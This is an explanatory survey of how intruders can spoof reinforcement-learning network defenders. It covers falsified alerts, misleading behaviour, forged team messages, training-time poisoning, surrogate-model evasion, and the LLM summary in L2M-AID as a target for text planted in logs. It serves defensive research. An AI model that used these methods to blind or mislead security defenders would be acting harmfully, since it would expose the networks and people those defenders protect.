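# Adversarial Spoofing of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Defenders in Network Security

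## How learned defenders see a network, and what it means to spoof them

Network defence means noticing intruders in a computer network and removing them before they do harm. In a large organisation, this is the job of a security operations centre, where analysts read a stream of alerts from detection software, most of it noise, and respond by isolating a host, killing a process or reinstalling the host from a clean image. Playbooks already automate part of this work with fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a host whenever an alert matches a known signature. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action to take, would replace these fixed rules with learned ones. Some researchers go further and divide the network among a team of learned defenders.

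A learned defender acts on alerts, log summaries and messages from its team-mates. An intruder who controls a machine inside the network may be able to influence all three. Spoofing means using that influence to give the defender a false picture of the network, so that it acts in the intruder's favour.

So far the problem is confined to research. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, reported from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that autonomous defence agents were "still not used in practice", and Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no production system that learned its response policy this way. Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*, attribute the lack of deployment to the size of real networks, the gap between simulators and reality, and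 weak robustness against adversarial attack.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so they maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same penalty now. Discounting matters in network defence because a missed intrusion may do its damage only much later.

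Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for training these defenders. The policy starts by choosing actions almost at random. It plays through a batch of episodes while the algorithm records the agent's observations, actions and rewards. A second neural network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. The update then makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turned out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse. PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from changing a lot in one round, to keep an unusually lucky batch from ruining it.

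This procedure teaches the neural network to associate particular alert flags with the responses that tended to lose fewer points when those flags were on. It does not give the network a concept of malware. The association is only as good as the relation between alerts and real intrusions during training.

Defenders train in simulators because training takes thousands and sometimes millions of episodes, each from a known starting state, and nobody can reset a working company network that often. Most of the work discussed here uses CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which models a network as hosts whose condition changes in discrete steps as blue agents (defenders), red agents (attackers) and green agents (ordinary users) act. Each agent receives only data it could conceivably observe with its tools, according to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*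 (2025). The CAGE challenges are public competitions built on CybORG. In the first two, a single defender guarded a small enterprise network, and the third used several defenders on a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). CAGE Challenge 4 returned to an enterprise network, with five defenders, episodes of 500 steps and subnets whose size changes between episodes. Its rewards are penalties, so returns are usually negative and a score closer to zero is better.

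### Why a team, and how a team trains

The simplest reason to divide a network among several defenders is that each policy then has far fewer actions to choose from. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) reports that each of the five defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 has up to 242 actions. A single controller acting for all five at once would have to choose among up to 242⁵ combinations, or roughly 830 billion.

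Other reasons for using a team of defenders come from the network itself. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) recommends teams where failed links split the network into fragments, or where defence has to continue after some defenders go down. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), from a NATO research group, describes the extreme case of computers aboard a military vehicle whose radio the enemy is jamming. Sensor data often can't be sent to a central station, so the defending software has to run on the vehicle and decide locally.

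Teams of defenders are harder to train than a single defender. Each defender's environment includes the others, whose policies keep changing while it learns. Two defenders may make contradictory edits to the same firewall list. Random exploration, which every learner needs, also adds up across the team. If each of five defenders tries a random action on a tenth of its steps, about 41 per cent of steps contain at least one random action (1 − 0.9⁵), and it is hard to tell whose choice caused a bad result.

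The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm may use information during training that no defender will have later. In Silva's version of multi-agent PPO, the critic receives a summary of all five defenders' observations, while each policy receives only its own. After training, the system drops the critic, and each defender acts on its local view and any messages the design allows. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls the idea "quite vague" and includes in it any information or coordination available only during training.

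The removal of the critic after training matters most for spoofing. During training, the critic takes in every subnet at once and learns from simulator data that nobody has tampered with. In operation, a defender with a false local reading has nothing comparable to check it against unless its designers add something.

### The network as a Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. "Partially observable" means that no agent observes the state directly. The model is a tuple, written here as ⟨I, S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩, although notation varies between papers. Each element has a counterpart in a network.

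| Element | Formal meaning | In a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | The defenders, five in CAGE Challenge 4 |
| S | The possible states | The full truth about every host: who has a session on it, with what privileges, and which services run |
| A | The joint actions, one per agent | Analyse a host, remove a process, restore a host, block traffic between zones, deploy a decoy |
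| P(s′ \| s, a) | The probability of each next state | How the network changes after the defenders act, including what the attacker and the users do |
| R(s, a) | One reward shared by the team | Penalties for lost services, for damage and for costly responses |
| Ω | The possible observations | Every pattern of alert flags, traffic settings and messages |
| O(o \| s′, a) | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the actions | The sensors, logs, detectors and message channels |
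| γ | The discount factor | The weight on later losses |

Each defender i has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of each action given hᵢ, the history of what that defender has observed and done. History matters because a single observation is ambiguous. A quiet host may be clean, or an intruder may control it and be waiting. The team aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of R.

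Mavroudis and colleagues treat the attacker as part of the environment rather than as an agent, so its behaviour is part of P. This is the common choice for training defenders. (A model that gives the attacker its own reward and policy is a partially observable Markov game.) Training finds a policy suited to one P and one O, or to the range of them that the simulator offers, on the assumption that these will still hold in deployment. An attacker can change either. It can tamper with a sensor, which changes O, or it can leave the sensors alone and steer the network into states whose accurate observations prompt the wrong response.

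### From an event to the policy's input

Suppose an intruder exploits a service on a server and starts a process there. The operating system logs the new process, a sensor collects the log entry, and a detector examines it. The detector may not raise an alert. In a modified version of CybORG, Oesch and colleagues set the chances of detection to values they considered realistic: 50 per cent for adding a user, 15 per cent for adding a process and 5 per cent for opening a session. If the detector does raise an alert, an encoder turns it into part of the list of numbers that the policy takes as input.

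In Silva's account of CAGE Challenge 4, that list has 210 entries. One entry gives the phase of the simulated mission. Three blocks of 59 entries describe subnets. Four of the five defenders each watch one subnet and have zeros in the other two blocks, while the fifth watches three. Within a block, 27 entries identify the subnet and describe which traffic is blocked and which should be. The other 32 are the alerts, with one flag for a malicious process and one for a malicious network connection at each of 16 host positions. The last 32 entries of the list hold messages, eight bits from each of the four teammates.

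The intruder's process therefore appears as a single 1 among the 210 entries of the defender's observation. The policy network uses these entries to compute a probability for each action, and the defender samples an action from those probabilities. It might be Restore, which wipes the server and takes five steps to finish.

The flag omits which detector raised it, how confident that detector was, and whether the log came from a machine the intruder controls. Because a forged alert and a true one produce the same input, the policy treats them the same way.

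An attacker can intervene at nearly every stage of this path. It chooses which events happen, and so which logs exist. With administrator rights on a host, it may delete or invent log entries before the sensor reads them. It may also attack the detector, the channel that carries the alert, or a team-mate whose eight-bit message arrives with the alert. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, describe the same exposure for reinforcement learning in general. They add that, beyond the observation, an attacker can target the reward signal, the stored experience from which the agent learns, and the actuator that carries out its choices. The defending software is also a target. Kott and colleagues assume that at least one computer on the platform is already compromised, or suspected to be, and that malware that has information about the defending agent will try to find and destroy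 it.

Learned defenders can be fragile even without spoofing. Oesch and colleagues found that a defender's performance depended heavily on the simulated probability that an attack step would show up, and they warn that an agent trained with the wrong probabilities may fail on a real network. A spoofing attacker deliberately makes the real probabilities differ from those used in training.

### Three routes

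The most direct way to spoof a defender is to alter its readings so that they no longer match the network's actual condition. Research on cooperative agents usually writes this as o′ = o + δ, where o is the correct observation and δ is the attacker's change, and caps the size of δ. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, lets the attacker perturb only the observations of compromised agents, and by a bounded amount, a setting meant to resemble sensor error. Such a cap suits cameras and speedometers better than alerts. An alert flag is either 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change is to flip it, and the natural limit in a network is how many flags the attacker can flip and on which hosts.

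Misleading behaviour works differently, because every sensor can function correctly. In Behzadan and Munir's examples of a self-driving car, blinding the cameras with a laser alters their readings, while rearranging obstacles on the road steers the car even though the cameras remain accurate. In a network, an intruder might run a conspicuous scan against a healthy database server so that the defender takes the server offline to restore it. The logs record the scan accurately, so signed logs and tamper-proof sensors offer no protection. The attacker needs no access beyond the ability to act on the network, which an intruder has by definition.

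The remaining route exists only in teams. An attacker can forge messages between defenders in transit, or take over one defender and send them from there. Strictly speaking, this is direct manipulation, since a message is one more reading, but it deserves separate treatment because an attacker with one captured team-mate can influence defenders whose own subnets and sensors it has never touched. Mavroudis and colleagues list eavesdropping and spoofing among the risks of communication between agents. Kott and colleagues conclude that an agent may have to "eschew collaboration" when the enemy is observing or impairing its links. That closes the route, but it also cuts off a deployed defender's only source of information about the rest of the network.

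### Poisoning, evasion and the merely unfamiliar

The timing of the manipulation matters as much as the route. Poisoning corrupts the policy during training, so the damage remains after the attacker stops. Evasion happens after training and leaves the policy unchanged, but the attacker supplies inputs that cause it to select poor actions.

Poisoning is hard to detect in a reinforcement learner. A defence for supervised learning can look for training data that has drifted from its usual distribution, but a reinforcement learner's data drifts even without an attack. Behzadan and Munir point out that this happens because the agent explores and its changing behaviour determines what it experiences next. The attacker can also tamper with the reward, which supervised learning does not have. A defender that keeps learning after deployment can be poisoned for as long as it learns, which is one reason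 Mavroudis and colleagues expect online learning to make assurance and security much harder.

How an attacker can evade a defender depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with the policy's internal weights can compute which change to the input will do the most harm. Without the weights, it can train a surrogate model to imitate the defender, work out an attack on the surrogate and use it on the real target. In Behzadan and Munir's earlier experiments with one type of learner, more than 70 per cent of the perturbations carried over between the two models. A team of defenders may be vulnerable to an attacker that knows even less. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack called Misalign, which learns how team-mates' observations are normally related by predicting each agent's from the others'. In several tasks,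 none of them specific to networks, it matched or outperformed imitation-based attacks while using less information.

A defender can also lose to an attacker that isn't trying to deceive it. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the early CAGE challenges tested defenders against scripted attackers without telling them which one they faced. If an attacker takes a route through the network that never came up in training, the defender's observations are accurate, but its policy has not learned to handle them. This failure of generalisation lowers the return, as spoofing does, so the two look the same in the score. They need different remedies, because more varied training helps with an unfamiliar attacker but does little about a forged alert.

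Misleading behaviour is the hardest kind of spoofing to distinguish from ordinary attack behaviour, because the logs are accurate in both cases. A workable test is whether the attacker would take the same action if no defender were watching. It would still take a shortcut to the database, so that action is ordinary, but it would have no reason to run a noisy scan of a machine it can't use, so the scan counts as misleading. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning will often do both, and their training gives them no reason to separate the two.

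### What a false alert costs

A small calculation shows how spoofing can make a sensible policy incur large penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for restoring a host and 10 for leaving a compromised host alone. These values are close to those in the simulators. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a penalty of 10 per step for a compromised operational server in an early CAGE challenge, and Rice and colleagues found that CAGE Challenge 4 deducts one point for each Restore. Suppose also that 2 per cent of hosts are compromised and that an alert is 20 times as likely on a compromised host as on a clean one.

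Before any alert, the odds of compromise are 0.02 to 0.98, or about 0.0204. An alert multiplies them by 20, to about 0.408, or a probability of 0.408 / 1.408, about 0.29. The expected loss from leaving the host alone is now 2.9, compared with 1 for restoring it, so restoring is the better choice even though 71 per cent of alerts are false. Without an alert, the expected loss from leaving a host alone is at most 0.2, so waiting is better. A policy trained under these conditions should learn to restore on an alert and otherwise do nothing, without ever computing the odds.

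If the attacker raises alerts on clean hosts as often as they occur on compromised ones, the multiplier drops from 20 to 1. The probability of compromise is then 0.02 both before and after an alert, so the alert carries no information. The trained policy still restores the host after every alert, and receives a penalty of 1 for each false one.

Suppose a network has 1,000 hosts, 20 of them compromised, and alerts appear on 60 per cent of the compromised hosts and 3 per cent of the clean ones. The penalty is 1 for each host restored and 10 for each compromised host missed. The defender restores about 41 hosts and misses 8 compromised ones, for a total penalty of about 121. If the attacker raises the alert rate on clean hosts to 60 per cent, the defender restores 600 hosts and still misses 8, for a penalty of 680, compared with 200 if it had done nothing.

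The attacker does not have to go that far. Restoring a host after an alert is worthwhile only while the probability that it is compromised is above 1 in 10, which requires alerts to be at least 5.4 times as likely on compromised hosts as on clean ones. In the example, the attacker only has to raise the rate of false alerts on clean hosts from 3 per cent to just over 11 per cent before the learned habit does worse than no defence. Retraining the defender to ignore alerts would limit the loss to 200 but would not bring it back down to 121, because the information that made the difference is gone.

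The example treats each host as a single decision, but in the simulators the defender loses points at every step until a compromise is removed. This increases the penalty for waiting and makes an early Restore more attractive. Learned defenders do restore often. In Silva's experiments on CAGE Challenge 4, the methods trained without a limit on operational costs averaged between 311 and 430 Restore actions per 500-step episode.

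## Learning from rare and hidden attacks: multi-agent intrusion detection

The example above took the detector's error rates as given, but they depend on the attacks the detector has learned from, and recorded attacks are scarce. Several groups have trained teams of reinforcement learners to detect intrusions, and their results show where this scarcity makes detection worse. These teams only label traffic, but a defender that isolates or restores machines would receive their labels as alerts.

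### One agent for each kind of attack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System*, Tellache, Mokhtari and colleagues (2024) gave each kind of attack its own agent and placed another agent, the decider, above them. Every first-level agent receives the same flow, a summary of one network connection's duration, packet sizes and similar measurements. The agent labels the flow as the attack it is assigned, some other attack, or normal traffic. It uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the reward for each label. The decider takes these estimates, three from each agent, and classifies the flow as one of the attacks or as normal traffic.

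An agent gains 1 for a correct label and loses 1 for a wrong one, unless the label involves the attack it is assigned to detect. It gains a larger amount, k, for recognising that attack and loses k for missing it or claiming it falsely. The designers set the discount factor to 0.01 because the label given to one flow has no effect on the next. Future rewards therefore have almost no weight, and each agent learns to classify single flows, much as an ordinary supervised classifier would. The agents are not a team in the Dec-POMDP sense, since they all have the same full view and each has its own reward. Landolt and colleagues apply the Dec-POMDP model to intrusion detection with agents that each monitor a different part of the network.

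The training data came from CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset for which researchers launched 14 kinds of attack on a test network over five days. After cleaning, the dataset contained 2,271,320 normal flows and 556,556 attack flows. Three kinds of attack made up 93 per cent of the attack flows, while Heartbleed, which reads secrets from a server's memory, had only 11 flows. Tellache and colleagues kept about 700,000 of the normal flows and trained on 80 per cent of each class. The table lists nine of the 14 attacks. Precision is the share of the detector's identifications that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases it found.

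| Attack | Training flows | Test flows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk (flooding) | 184,099 | 46,025 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Port scan | 127,043 | 31,761 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DoS slowloris | 4,637 | 1,159 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bot | 1,565 | 391 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Web, brute force | 1,206 | 301 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Web, cross-site scripting | 522 | 130 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Infiltration | 29 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
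| Web, SQL injection | 17 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Heartbleed | 9 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Overall accuracy was 99 per cent, but this barely reflects performance on the rarest attacks. The three rarest make up 13 of the 251,312 test flows, so missing them all would lower accuracy by about 0.005 percentage points. The detector found two of the four SQL injections, but its precision of 0.01 implies that it also wrongly labelled about 200 other flows as SQL injections. However, it labelled most of the web attacks it missed as other types of web attack, which would still raise an alarm.

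Tellache and colleagues also tested the detector on two attacks withheld from its training data, cross-site scripting and slowloris, which ties up a server by opening many connections and finishing none. The detector still caught 91 per cent of the cross-site scripting, which resembles the other web attacks, but only 33 per cent of slowloris, even though four other denial-of-service attacks remained in the training data. After they retrained the two relevant agents and the decider for 20 episodes, recall on slowloris rose to 98 per cent. This update takes little computation because the design is modular. But the retraining used 80 per cent of the withheld flows, which for slowloris means more than 4,600 labelled examples, and defenders would not have that many when a new attack first appears.

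*L2M-AID* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) responds to attacks on an industrial plant as well as labelling them. Separate agents monitor the network, analyse hosts, look up threat intelligence and carry out responses. A large language model condenses their alerts into a shared summary, which every agent receives along with its local view. The agents learn by multi-agent PPO with one shared reward, so they form a Dec-POMDP team. On SWaT, a dataset from a working water-treatment testbed with seven normal days and four days containing 36 attacks, L2M-AID detected 97.2 per cent of attacks with 0.9 per cent false positives. A single PPO agent detected 91.2 per cent with 3.1 per cent false positives.

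Most of that advantage may come from the language model. On a second, synthetic dataset, the full system detected 94.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 86.3 per cent for the same team without the summary and 83.1 per cent for the single agent. The summary is also an obvious target, since text an intruder plants in a log might mislead every agent at once.

### Twenty malicious events in a million

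A detector can do well on tests like these and still produce mostly false alerts on a working network, where attacks are far rarer. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records are malicious. A detector that flags 99 per cent of malicious records and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 20 true alerts (0.99 × 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,980), so only about 2 per cent of its alerts would be real.

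Catching every malicious record would leave that share at 2 per cent. The false alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000 before half the alerts were real. Axelsson thought most operators would have lost faith in a system well before then. He also recalled old advice that intruders should try a burglar alarm during a building's normal hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker who can raise false alerts at will doesn't need to wait for those hours.

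Learned detectors have much higher false alarm rates than Axelsson's 1 in 50,000. Tellache and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.16 per cent, but this is an average over classes. The share of normal flows that the detector labels as any kind of attack is more comparable to Axelsson's rate. The detector's recall on normal traffic was 0.99, so that share is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 false alerts per million normal flows. Xu and colleagues' rate of 0.9 per cent would give about 9,000.

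The mix of malicious and benign traffic in training affects any policy that acts on the alerts. If half the training events are malicious, the same detector's alerts are right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a defender trained on them will learn to restore a host at once. On Axelsson's network, it would do so in response to about 1,000 false alarms a day. An alert there means only a 2 per cent chance of compromise, which doesn't justify a Restore at the penalties used earlier, so the defender would need evidence from another source before acting.

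### Attacks without labels, and rewards that come late

CIC-IDS-2017 has dependable labels because the people who recorded it also launched the attacks. A company's own logs come with no such key. Somebody has to notice an intrusion before anyone can label it, so a successful covert attack stays in the data as normal traffic. Suppose a company suffered 100 intrusions and found 60. A detector that reproduced its labels perfectly would appear to catch everything while missing 40. One that caught all 100 would lose reward for 40 supposed false alarms, so training would steer it away from exactly the methods that had worked. Axelsson points out that an attacker can bring this about on purpose, by getting a detector that learns what is normal used to illegitimate activity. In the terms used here, that is poisoning by indirect manipulation. (Simulators avoid the labelling problem, since they keep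 the true state of every host.)

Delay is a separate problem for defenders that respond to attacks. Ignoring a stolen password causes no immediate loss, but the damage may follow weeks later, after thousands of other decisions. Discounting shrinks such a distant loss almost to zero. Without discounting, the loss would keep its full size, but the learner would still have to work out which decisions caused it.

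Recorded datasets remove this difficulty by supplying a label with each flow, so a good score on them is not evidence that a detector has solved it. Chizengwe and Ndlovu (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed 5G Security*, set the discount factor of their three-agent detector to 0.99 so that the agents would weigh later consequences. But the agents' decisions have no later consequences, because the next record in the file is the same whatever they decide. Xu and colleagues' main test also uses recorded data, from a water plant. They report that their system kept the plant's process about twice as stable as the single agent did, but this result is hard to interpret because the recorded pressures and water levels cannot respond to a defender's actions.

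Public datasets also become outdated. CIC-IDS-2017 is nine years old, and a test set drawn from the same five days as the training set cannot measure how much traffic and attacks have changed since. Chizengwe and Ndlovu trained and tested the same design on two older datasets. It reached 96.94 per cent accuracy on NSL-KDD, which is based on late-1990s traffic, and 85.15 per cent on the more varied UNSW-NB15 from 2015, where it flagged 24.5 per cent of normal records as attacks. Neither dataset contains traffic from the 5G networks that the detector is meant for.

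### Making rare attacks count for more

The simplest remedy for imbalance is to increase the rewards and penalties for rare classes, as Tellache and colleagues do with k. This has only a modest effect on its own. Suppose an agent must decide whether a flow is its own attack, with probability p, or normal traffic. At k = 1, claiming the attack has the higher expected reward when p is above 1/2. For general k the threshold is (k + 1)/(3k + 1), which never drops below 1/3, because the penalty for a false claim is also k. Their weighted loss has a larger effect. Training reduces the squared error in the estimated rewards, and they multiply the error by a weight before squaring it, so a flow with a weight of 10 counts as much as 100 ordinary flows. The nine Heartbleed flows can then count as much as 900 ordinary flows, but the agent still has only nine examples to learn from.

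Resampling changes the data instead. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns single-agent detectors, keeps every attack flow in the training set and randomly discards normal flows until the two groups are the same size. This helps the detector learn the attacks but leads it to overestimate how common they are. Resampling the test set in the same way can also inflate the results. Tellache and colleagues tested on 140,001 normal flows, whereas 20 per cent of all normal flows would have been about 454,000. If the false Bot alarms came from normal traffic, restoring the missing flows would cut precision on that class from 0.35 to about 0.14.

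A learning agent can also choose the training records. *Adversarial environment reinforcement learning algorithm for intrusion detection* (Caminero Fernández, López Martín and Carro Martínez, 2019) uses one agent to select records from the training set and another to classify them. The classifier earns rewards for correct labels and the selector for the classifier's mistakes, so the selector increasingly chooses records that the classifier currently gets wrong. Weighted accuracy exceeded 0.8 on two datasets, with the largest gains on under-represented labels. Tellache and colleagues caution that this kind of adversarial training may not converge. The selector is also a much weaker opponent than an attacker trained jointly with a defender in a simulator, because it can only choose existing records. *SA3C-ID* (2025) calls its second agent an attacker, but likewise bases both agents' rewards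 on classification results.

Other methods create synthetic examples. Ma's *AESMOTE* added synthetic minority oversampling to Caminero Fernández and colleagues' method. The oversampling creates a new point on the line between a rare example and a near neighbour of the same class. Ben Makhlouf, Kilani and colleagues (2025) combined generative AI with deep reinforcement learning in *A Hybrid Approach to Improve the Intrusion Detection Systems*. They consider autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it, a promising source of diverse and realistic samples.

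Xu and colleagues went furthest in this direction. They turned a public catalogue of industrial attack techniques into a graph that gives the probability of moving from one tactic to the next, and used it to generate sequences absent from the original SWaT attacks. A generative network that had learned the plant's normal dynamics then added each sequence to the sensor data. If an attack falsified a tank's level reading, the network changed the related flow reading to match the hydraulics. Their 94.5 per cent detection rate was measured on these attacks, which they call zero-day, or previously unknown. The order of the steps was new, but every technique was already in the catalogue, and the data depend on the generator's model of how each technique affects a plant.

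None of these methods produces a kind of attack that is missing from both the data and the catalogue. Reweighting and selection reuse existing records, oversampling creates new ones that lie between them, and a generator recombines what its designers gave it. Recall on slowloris was 33 per cent even though the training set contained close relatives of it, so a detector may also miss most attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

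### Where a spoofer has most room

Training corrects a policy only on the examples in the training data. The data contains 184,099 examples of DoS Hulk, enough to determine the detector's answer for most variants of that attack, but only 17 of SQL injection. Between and around those 17 examples, the detector's answer depends on how the neural network happened to interpolate, and many different answers would have fitted the training data equally well. An attacker who changes the timing or size of its packets can leave the small region that the examples cover and still carry out the same attack.

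The same looseness helps an attacker who wants false alarms. Heavy weights on a few examples tend to make the network apply the attack label well beyond them, which would account for the 200 or so false alarms for SQL injection. An intruder who discovered which harmless traffic triggers these alarms could send it on purpose, and the log entries would be accurate. Poisoning also becomes easier, because nine forged flows would match the number of genuine training examples for Heartbleed, and the weighting would amplify them just as much. These are inferences from the class counts and error rates, and Tellache and colleagues ran no such attacks.

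Adding more detectors doesn't necessarily improve the detection of rare attacks. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compares ways of combining detection models on 100,000 flows from CIC-IDS-2017. The best single model and a majority vote both reached 99.5 per cent accuracy. But on classes that each made up less than 5 per cent of traffic, the best model found 75 per cent of attacks and the majority vote found only 59 per cent. When only one member of a team recognises a rare attack, the others can outvote it, and the attacker has fewer members to fool.

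### Tests on manipulated inputs

Tellache and colleagues did not test their detector on manipulated inputs. Neither did Xu and colleagues, who leave prompt injection and data poisoning to future work. Chizengwe and Ndlovu did test theirs. Their detector splits each traffic record into three parts, one for each agent. Each agent votes to allow or flag the record, and the majority decides.

Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method. It uses the policy's weights to work out whether raising or lowering each input would increase the error, then shifts every input in the harmful direction by the same amount, ε. The inputs run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.20 shifts each one by a fifth of the range. In a milder attack, the experimenters added random noise of up to 0.1 to some agents' observations, at a nominal rate of 20 per cent.

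| Condition | NSL-KDD accuracy | NSL-KDD false positives | UNSW-NB15 accuracy | UNSW-NB15 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 96.94% | 3.38% | 85.15% | 24.50% |
| Gradient attack, ε = 0.20 | 46.80% | 38.13% | 39.89% | 85.06% |
| Random noise, 20% | 84.91% | 8.00% | 82.53% | 19.31% |

Much smaller shifts also cut accuracy on NSL-KDD sharply, to 66.82 per cent at ε = 0.05 and 43.58 per cent at 0.10, which was slightly worse than at 0.20. These figures come from single runs, but the drop is too large to dismiss. The experiment also assumes an unusually well-placed attacker who knows the weights and can alter every numerical measurement in every record. A real intruder controls only its own packets, so causing the jump in false positives on normal traffic would require access to the sensor or to the channel behind it. Real measurements must also be consistent with one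 another. For example, a flow's total size has to agree with its packet count and average packet size. The experiment kept each value between 0 and 1 but did not enforce such relations.

The noise results are less reliable. Chizengwe and Ndlovu call this attack poisoning, but it is a form of evasion because training had already ended. Accuracy was lower at the 5 and 10 per cent settings than at 20 per cent, which they attribute to the voting rule and to chance. The size of the drop is also odd, at more than 12 points on NSL-KDD. If each of three agents has a 5 per cent chance of corruption at each step, about 86 per cent of steps stay clean (0.95³), so the noise would have to spoil more than four in five decisions at the corrupted steps. Random noise of that size seems unlikely to do so, and the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to compare a compromised team-mate with a forged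 input. The published scores also pool all kinds of attack, so they do not show whether the rare ones were easier to disguise.

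## False compromise readings during training: the software-defined network experiments

Work on directly falsified readings in network defence starts with two experiments on software-defined networks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) tampered with a defender while it was still learning, whereas Chizengwe and Ndlovu later altered a detector's inputs only after it had finished learning. The 2018 defender also acted on the network instead of labelling traffic. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, De Vel and colleagues (2019) used a larger network and an attacker who could see only part of it. Both experiments used a single defender that saw the whole network, so neither tested a team.

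The 2018 paper assumes that the defender keeps collecting data and updating its policy while in service, which leaves it open to this poisoning. A policy trained in a sealed simulator and then frozen would be safe from it.

### One defender for the whole network

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller controls how every switch forwards traffic. A defender connected to the controller can disconnect a machine with a single instruction. Han and colleagues emulated networks of 32 nodes and 48 links in 2018 and 100 nodes and 172 links in 2019, both on ordinary servers.

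The defender receives one bit for each node, where 1 means compromised, and one bit for each link, where 1 means working. In the larger network, that makes 272 bits. The node bits come from a system that detects 90 per cent of compromises. In the 2018 experiments, this system raised no false alarms before the attacker added some, so until then a 1 always meant that the node was compromised.

At each step, the defender can isolate and patch one node, reconnect one node, move the critical server to a standby location, or do nothing. With 100 nodes, it has slightly more than 200 possible actions. The reward depends on whether the critical server is compromised, how many nodes can still reach it, and how many nodes are compromised. It also includes a penalty for moving the server and depends on whether the action was valid. Isolating a node that is already isolated, for example, is invalid.

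The attacker starts with a few compromised nodes and spreads along links towards the critical server, and it must compromise every node on the way. Without tampering, the trained defenders kept the server safe. They preserved 92 of the 100 nodes in one setup and 82 in another, counting a node as preserved if it was clean and could still reach the server. In the second setup, the defender isolated five nodes in a fixed order and gave up 18 in all to save the rest.

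### Choosing which readings to falsify

Han and colleagues trained defenders with two algorithms, double deep Q-networks (DDQN) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). DDQN estimates the return from each action, called its Q-value, and chooses the action with the highest Q-value. A3C learns a probability for each action and, like PPO, uses a critic. Both learn from experiences, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. DDQN stores its experiences and trains on batches of them, while A3C trains on experiences that several parallel copies of the agent have just gathered.

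The attacker changes the next state before the defender sees it. It marks a clean node as compromised (a false positive) and a compromised node as clean (a false negative). To choose the nodes, it tries each one in turn and keeps the changes that most reduce the Q-value of the action the defender would have taken next. Against A3C, it keeps the changes that most reduce that action's probability instead.

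This damages learning because DDQN judges an action partly by the state it leads to. Suppose isolating a node earns a reward of 0.2 and leads to a state worth 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the defender moves its estimate for that action towards 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. If false readings make the next state look worth only 0.1, the target drops to 0.29, and the defender learns to undervalue a good action. The false readings may also lead the defender to choose the wrong action at the next step.

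In the 2018 experiments, an attacker with full access to the defender's model falsified only two readings per step, at any nodes it chose. This cut the average number of nodes preserved from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. When Han and colleagues restricted the attacker to two possible nodes for each kind of error, the attack weakened, but the defender still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as it did without tampering. The attack also remained effective when it was limited to the first three steps of each training episode. Reversing the sign of 5 per cent of the rewards did much less harm. It delayed training, sometimes for a long time, but the defender still learned the best actions.

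For both algorithms, the two false-negative nodes the attacker chose were machines it held from the start. An intruder with administrator rights on those machines could plausibly suppress their alerts. False positives would be harder to produce in a real attack because they have to appear on machines the attacker does not control. An attacker who cannot alter logs at all would have to mislead the defender through ordinary-looking activity, as *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes.

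### A surrogate with a partial view

In the 2019 experiments, the attacker could no longer inspect the defender. It knew 34 of the 100 nodes in the first setup and 51 in the second. It trained its own DDQN agent on the visible part of the network and used this surrogate to decide which readings to falsify. It could add at most two false positives and two false negatives per step, changing at most four of the 272 bits. It had to choose the false positives from a list of four, six or eight nodes and the false negatives from a list of two.

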